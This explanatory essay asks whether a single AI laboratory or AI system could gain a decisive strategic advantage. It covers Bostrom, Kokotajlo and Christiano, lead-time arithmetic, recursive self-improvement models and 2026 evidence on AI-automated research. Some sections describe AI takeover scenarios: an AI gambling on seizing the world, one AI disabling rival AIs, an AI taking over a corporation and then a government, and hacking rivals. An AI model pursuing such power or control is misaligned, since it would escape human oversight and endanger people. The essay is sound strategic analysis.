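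The process resembles a data feedback loop, except that it doesn't need customers. A search engine learns from clicks only if people use it, but a laboratory could use its best model for its own research and never release it. Latecomers in other markets won because users could easily try a second product or preferred something different, but neither would help against a leader that wasn't selling anything. The leader might also use its advantage outside the market, for example by breaking into a rival's computers.

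The usual terms for this possibility come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world. If it uses that advantage to become the single highest decision-maker, able to solve all the major problems of global coordination, Bostrom calls the result a singleton, which is a unipolar rather than a multipolar outcome.

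### Bostrom's case for one winner

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of his chapter, reports that the leading project in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

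A head start of this size hardly matters if the takeoff lasts for decades, because the follower goes through almost all of it alongside the leader. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower has started. The outcome is harder to predict if it lasts about a year. Bostrom notes that a follower could begin its own takeoff before the leader finishes and still end up far behind, because progress may be fastest in the final stage.

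He also thinks that an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. Suppose an attempt to take over the world has a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of ending in destruction. Most governments would refuse the gamble, but an AI that cared only about its average result might accept it. People planning a takeover also have to worry about their allies' loyalty.

All of this assumes that the copies of the AI act as one agent. Katja Grace notes that copies that together outperformed all of humanity could still work for different people.

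### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small lead in AI could become total in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a small project could overtake the world once its AI could improve the abilities it used to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom splits slightly less than one more on average, but grows if it splits slightly more than one. He thought a laboratory might cross a similar threshold after an advance that looked minor.

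Hanson, who expects innovation to come in many small pieces, doubted that any one project could gain so much from a single insight. In a comment that Katja Grace quotes, he said he had worked in AI for nine years and "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In his experience, most large systems depended on getting many details right. A competitor can copy, buy or rediscover those details one at a time.

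The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is probably the best counterexample to Hanson's view of architecture. But it didn't produce a single winner either. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to Grace's summary, objected that a small group with better technology will make slower progress than the rest of the world unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought possible but unlikely. By the same calculation, a laboratory with a $100 billion budget would need to become only 100 times as productive. The growth of AI companies since 2014 has weakened this objection, though their rivals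 have grown too.

### What a three-month lead is worth

The size of an advantage depends on both the lead and the speed of progress. Imagine two laboratories on the same path, one of them L months ahead. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Here capability means something like the amount of useful research a laboratory's AI can do. With a three-month lead, the formula gives:

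| Capability doubles | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 1.2 times |
| Every 4 months | 1.7 times |
| Every month | 8 times |
| Twice a month | 64 times |

The ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same as long as the doubling time is constant, however fast they grow. The leader can pull further ahead in relative terms only if growth accelerates.

A simple form of acceleration makes capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. If the leader has r months left before its own T, a follower L months behind has r + L months left. The leader's advantage is then

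(r + L) / r = 1 + L/r

| Time left for the leader | Advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| A quarter of a month | 13 times |

No real system can become infinitely capable, so growth must slow before T. If both laboratories face the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and they are equal again. The leader might have an enormous advantage for a few weeks and then lose it. To make the advantage permanent, it would have to use that time to stop the follower or to secure resources the follower could no longer get.

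### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

These calculations assume that the lead stays at three months. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that a project could keep a lead of about this length, and that it might be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a gradual takeoff that would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

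His argument starts from military history. A few iron-hulled steamships could have beaten all the wooden warships of a decade or two earlier, and a modern air force would easily beat the planes of 30 years before. Kokotajlo concluded that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else. (This comparison overstates the invader's advantage, since an army sent back 30 years might soon run out of fuel and spare parts.) If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be enough.

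Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo thought an AI laboratory could keep one, because people would still have to do much of the spying and leaking and would not become 100 times faster at it. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Investors or a parent company could also support a laboratory for several years while it sold little and kept its discoveries secret.

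In his model, each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, and projects with more ideas discover new ones faster. The project with the most secrets therefore pulls ahead of each rival, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total.

In early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that this part of the argument contained a "big mistake" because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 120 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 10 ideas a month, the rival is 12 months behind. If AI makes everyone 10 times faster, the rival discovers 100 a month and is 1.2 months behind. The leader would then need 1,200 secret ideas to keep its 12-month lead.

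Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader instead gets 90% of its ideas from public research, that research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance then grows a little, while the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

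In the first formula above, this means that the lead (L) can fall along with the doubling time (D). Suppose the doubling time drops from four months to 0.4 months. If the lead also drops, from three months to 0.3 months, the leader's advantage stays at 1.7 times. If the lead stays at three months, the advantage rises to about 180 times. The dispute is therefore largely about whether leads shrink as quickly as progress speeds up.

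Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still thought that a single winner was possible and that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. That makes secrecy and the concentration of research more important than the length of today's lead.

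### Imitation, computing power and rivals acting together

So far, followers have caught up quickly by hiring researchers, reading publications and training their models on answers from the leader's models. Keeping the best model secret would block only the last of these, and rivals could still make the same discoveries on their own.

Shortages of computing power could slow a takeoff even if automated researchers were cheap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 large experiments a month can run only 100, even if its AI suggests 10,000. It gains only if the AI is better at choosing which to run or finds a way to make them smaller.

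Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one stage 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that stage can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce spurts of growth, and they mention data and human judgement as other possible limits.

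But a shortage of chips could also help the leader. A better model can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to build the next model. If research depends mainly on computing power, the laboratory with the most chips could stay ahead even if everyone knew its methods.

Laboratories also learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research becomes. Improvements build on one another when the number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1.

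Suppose each of two laboratories scores 0.7 on its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain a takeoff alone, because that requires a score above 1, but together they reach 1.1. If one of them starts to hide its results while still reading the other's, the combined score falls to 0.7, which stops the acceleration that would have made the hidden results so valuable. A laboratory that scored above 1 by itself could hide its results and still sustain a takeoff.

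Burtsev's model also limits how fast improvements can compound. If the number is 1.5 and a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how much computing power the lab has.

Weaker projects could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depends on talented people working closely together. He also noted that a successful coalition would itself be a single project. An open coalition might share its results so widely that the leader could use them too, while a secretive one would have to put a few people in charge.

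### Attack and defence between AI systems

If two powerful AI systems do exist at the same time, one may still eliminate the other. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call the question of how likely a single winner is the polarity problem. In their basic model, the first AI tries to disable the second before it can protect itself. The first AI succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

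For example, if the second AI appears five days after the first and needs ten days to secure itself, the first has 15 days to prepare a successful attack. The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model because both systems go through the same takeoff. Bostrom treats it as central because he asks how far apart their abilities will be.

In the model, a unipolar outcome is certain if attacks take less time than defences or if the lag is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a defender who invests enough may find nearly all of them, and the advantage can shift. One of their worked examples gives at least a 92% chance of a single winner, but this is not a forecast, because they chose the underlying probabilities for illustration.

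More realistic versions of the model make a single winner less likely. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing an attack. To become the single winner, it also has to defeat every rival. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all is 59%.

All these versions assume that the AI systems want power and don't make deals with one another. They also assume that one successful attack removes a rival permanently, which would be hard to do to a system that runs in many data centres and is protected by a nuclear-armed state.

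Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a multipolar outcome would probably be safer for people. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has a 90% chance of not sharing them, while about a tenth of a large group would share them. This reasoning is weaker if the systems have similar flaws. Today's models already make many of the same mistakes, so ten systems trained in similar ways might all fail to share human values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could suffer in a long conflict between AI systems.

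### The evidence from 2026

AI already does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that edit whole files. In September 2026 the company said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figures are uncertain.

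OpenAI's use of AI has risen quickly too. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were benefiting from a better model before competitors could use it.

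AI can do more of the work without speeding up the whole process by much. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Individual workers report larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an estimate of about four times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. They warn that such self-reports are hard to interpret.

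Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three effects:

return on research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They put the return on research at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and take the effect of algorithms on it to be 6.5, so making algorithms three times as efficient raises the index by about 7 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).

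Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%. At that rate, a gain of 7 points makes research a little less than twice as productive, but research would need to become about three times as productive for the acceleration to continue. Each improvement is therefore smaller than the last. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

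The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort has grown much faster than assumed, the return on research is lower and the threshold is higher.

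Two of the researchers called the calculation "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities. They said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might speed up easily tested work, such as making code more efficient, without improving as quickly at other things. A laboratory could then be far ahead in AI research but still lack the broader abilities needed to dominate the world.

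The calculation is also of little use for predicting whether one laboratory would win, because it covers AI progress as a whole. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that all the major American laboratories will automate large parts of their research. The lead among frontier models has recently changed hands every few weeks, so several laboratories might reach that point within months of one another, unless one is further ahead with a model it hasn't released.

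### Government projects, seizures of power and slowdowns

One project could also gain control without runaway growth if a government merged the leading laboratories. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the strategic case that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian governments could use. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the decisive advantage as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, since a powerful technology might not let one superpower overcome another.

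If a government merged its country's five independent laboratories into one project, that project could combine their chips and secrets, and its staff could no longer move to a domestic competitor. But Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than American ones, so a merger in the United States would probably leave at least two projects in the world. Christiano considers a decisive lead much more plausible for a major country than for a company, according to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

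Rivals might not wait for such a project to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the situation to the early nuclear race, in which a country that expected its enemy to get the bomb first could give in or try to destroy the enemy's programme. The leader also has a reason to act before its monopoly ends. But the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. Readers of Katja Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have done so. One noted that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

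A company or an AI system could also seize power without defeating a country in war. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation that gains control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, perhaps after its own AI has taken over the corporation. Some of Grace's readers mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others replied that these conquests owed much to local allies and disease, and Kokotajlo responded that an AI could find human allies too. For this kind of takeover, access to important institutions might matter more than a few months' lead in research.

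The effects of an agreement to slow down would depend on its terms. If capability doubles every month, a leader that is three months ahead is eight times as capable as its rival. If both slow to one doubling every four months, the leader is still eight times as capable, but the rival needs 12 months instead of three to reach the leader's current level. A limit on capability would let the rival catch up once the leader reached the limit. If only the leader slowed down, the rival could overtake it.

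Any such agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Bostrom expected large projects to be easy to monitor but thought small ones designed to be secret could be hard to find. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for advanced AI and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. A cartel strong enough to stop everyone else from building advanced AI would itself be close to a singleton, even if several governments and laboratories belonged to it.
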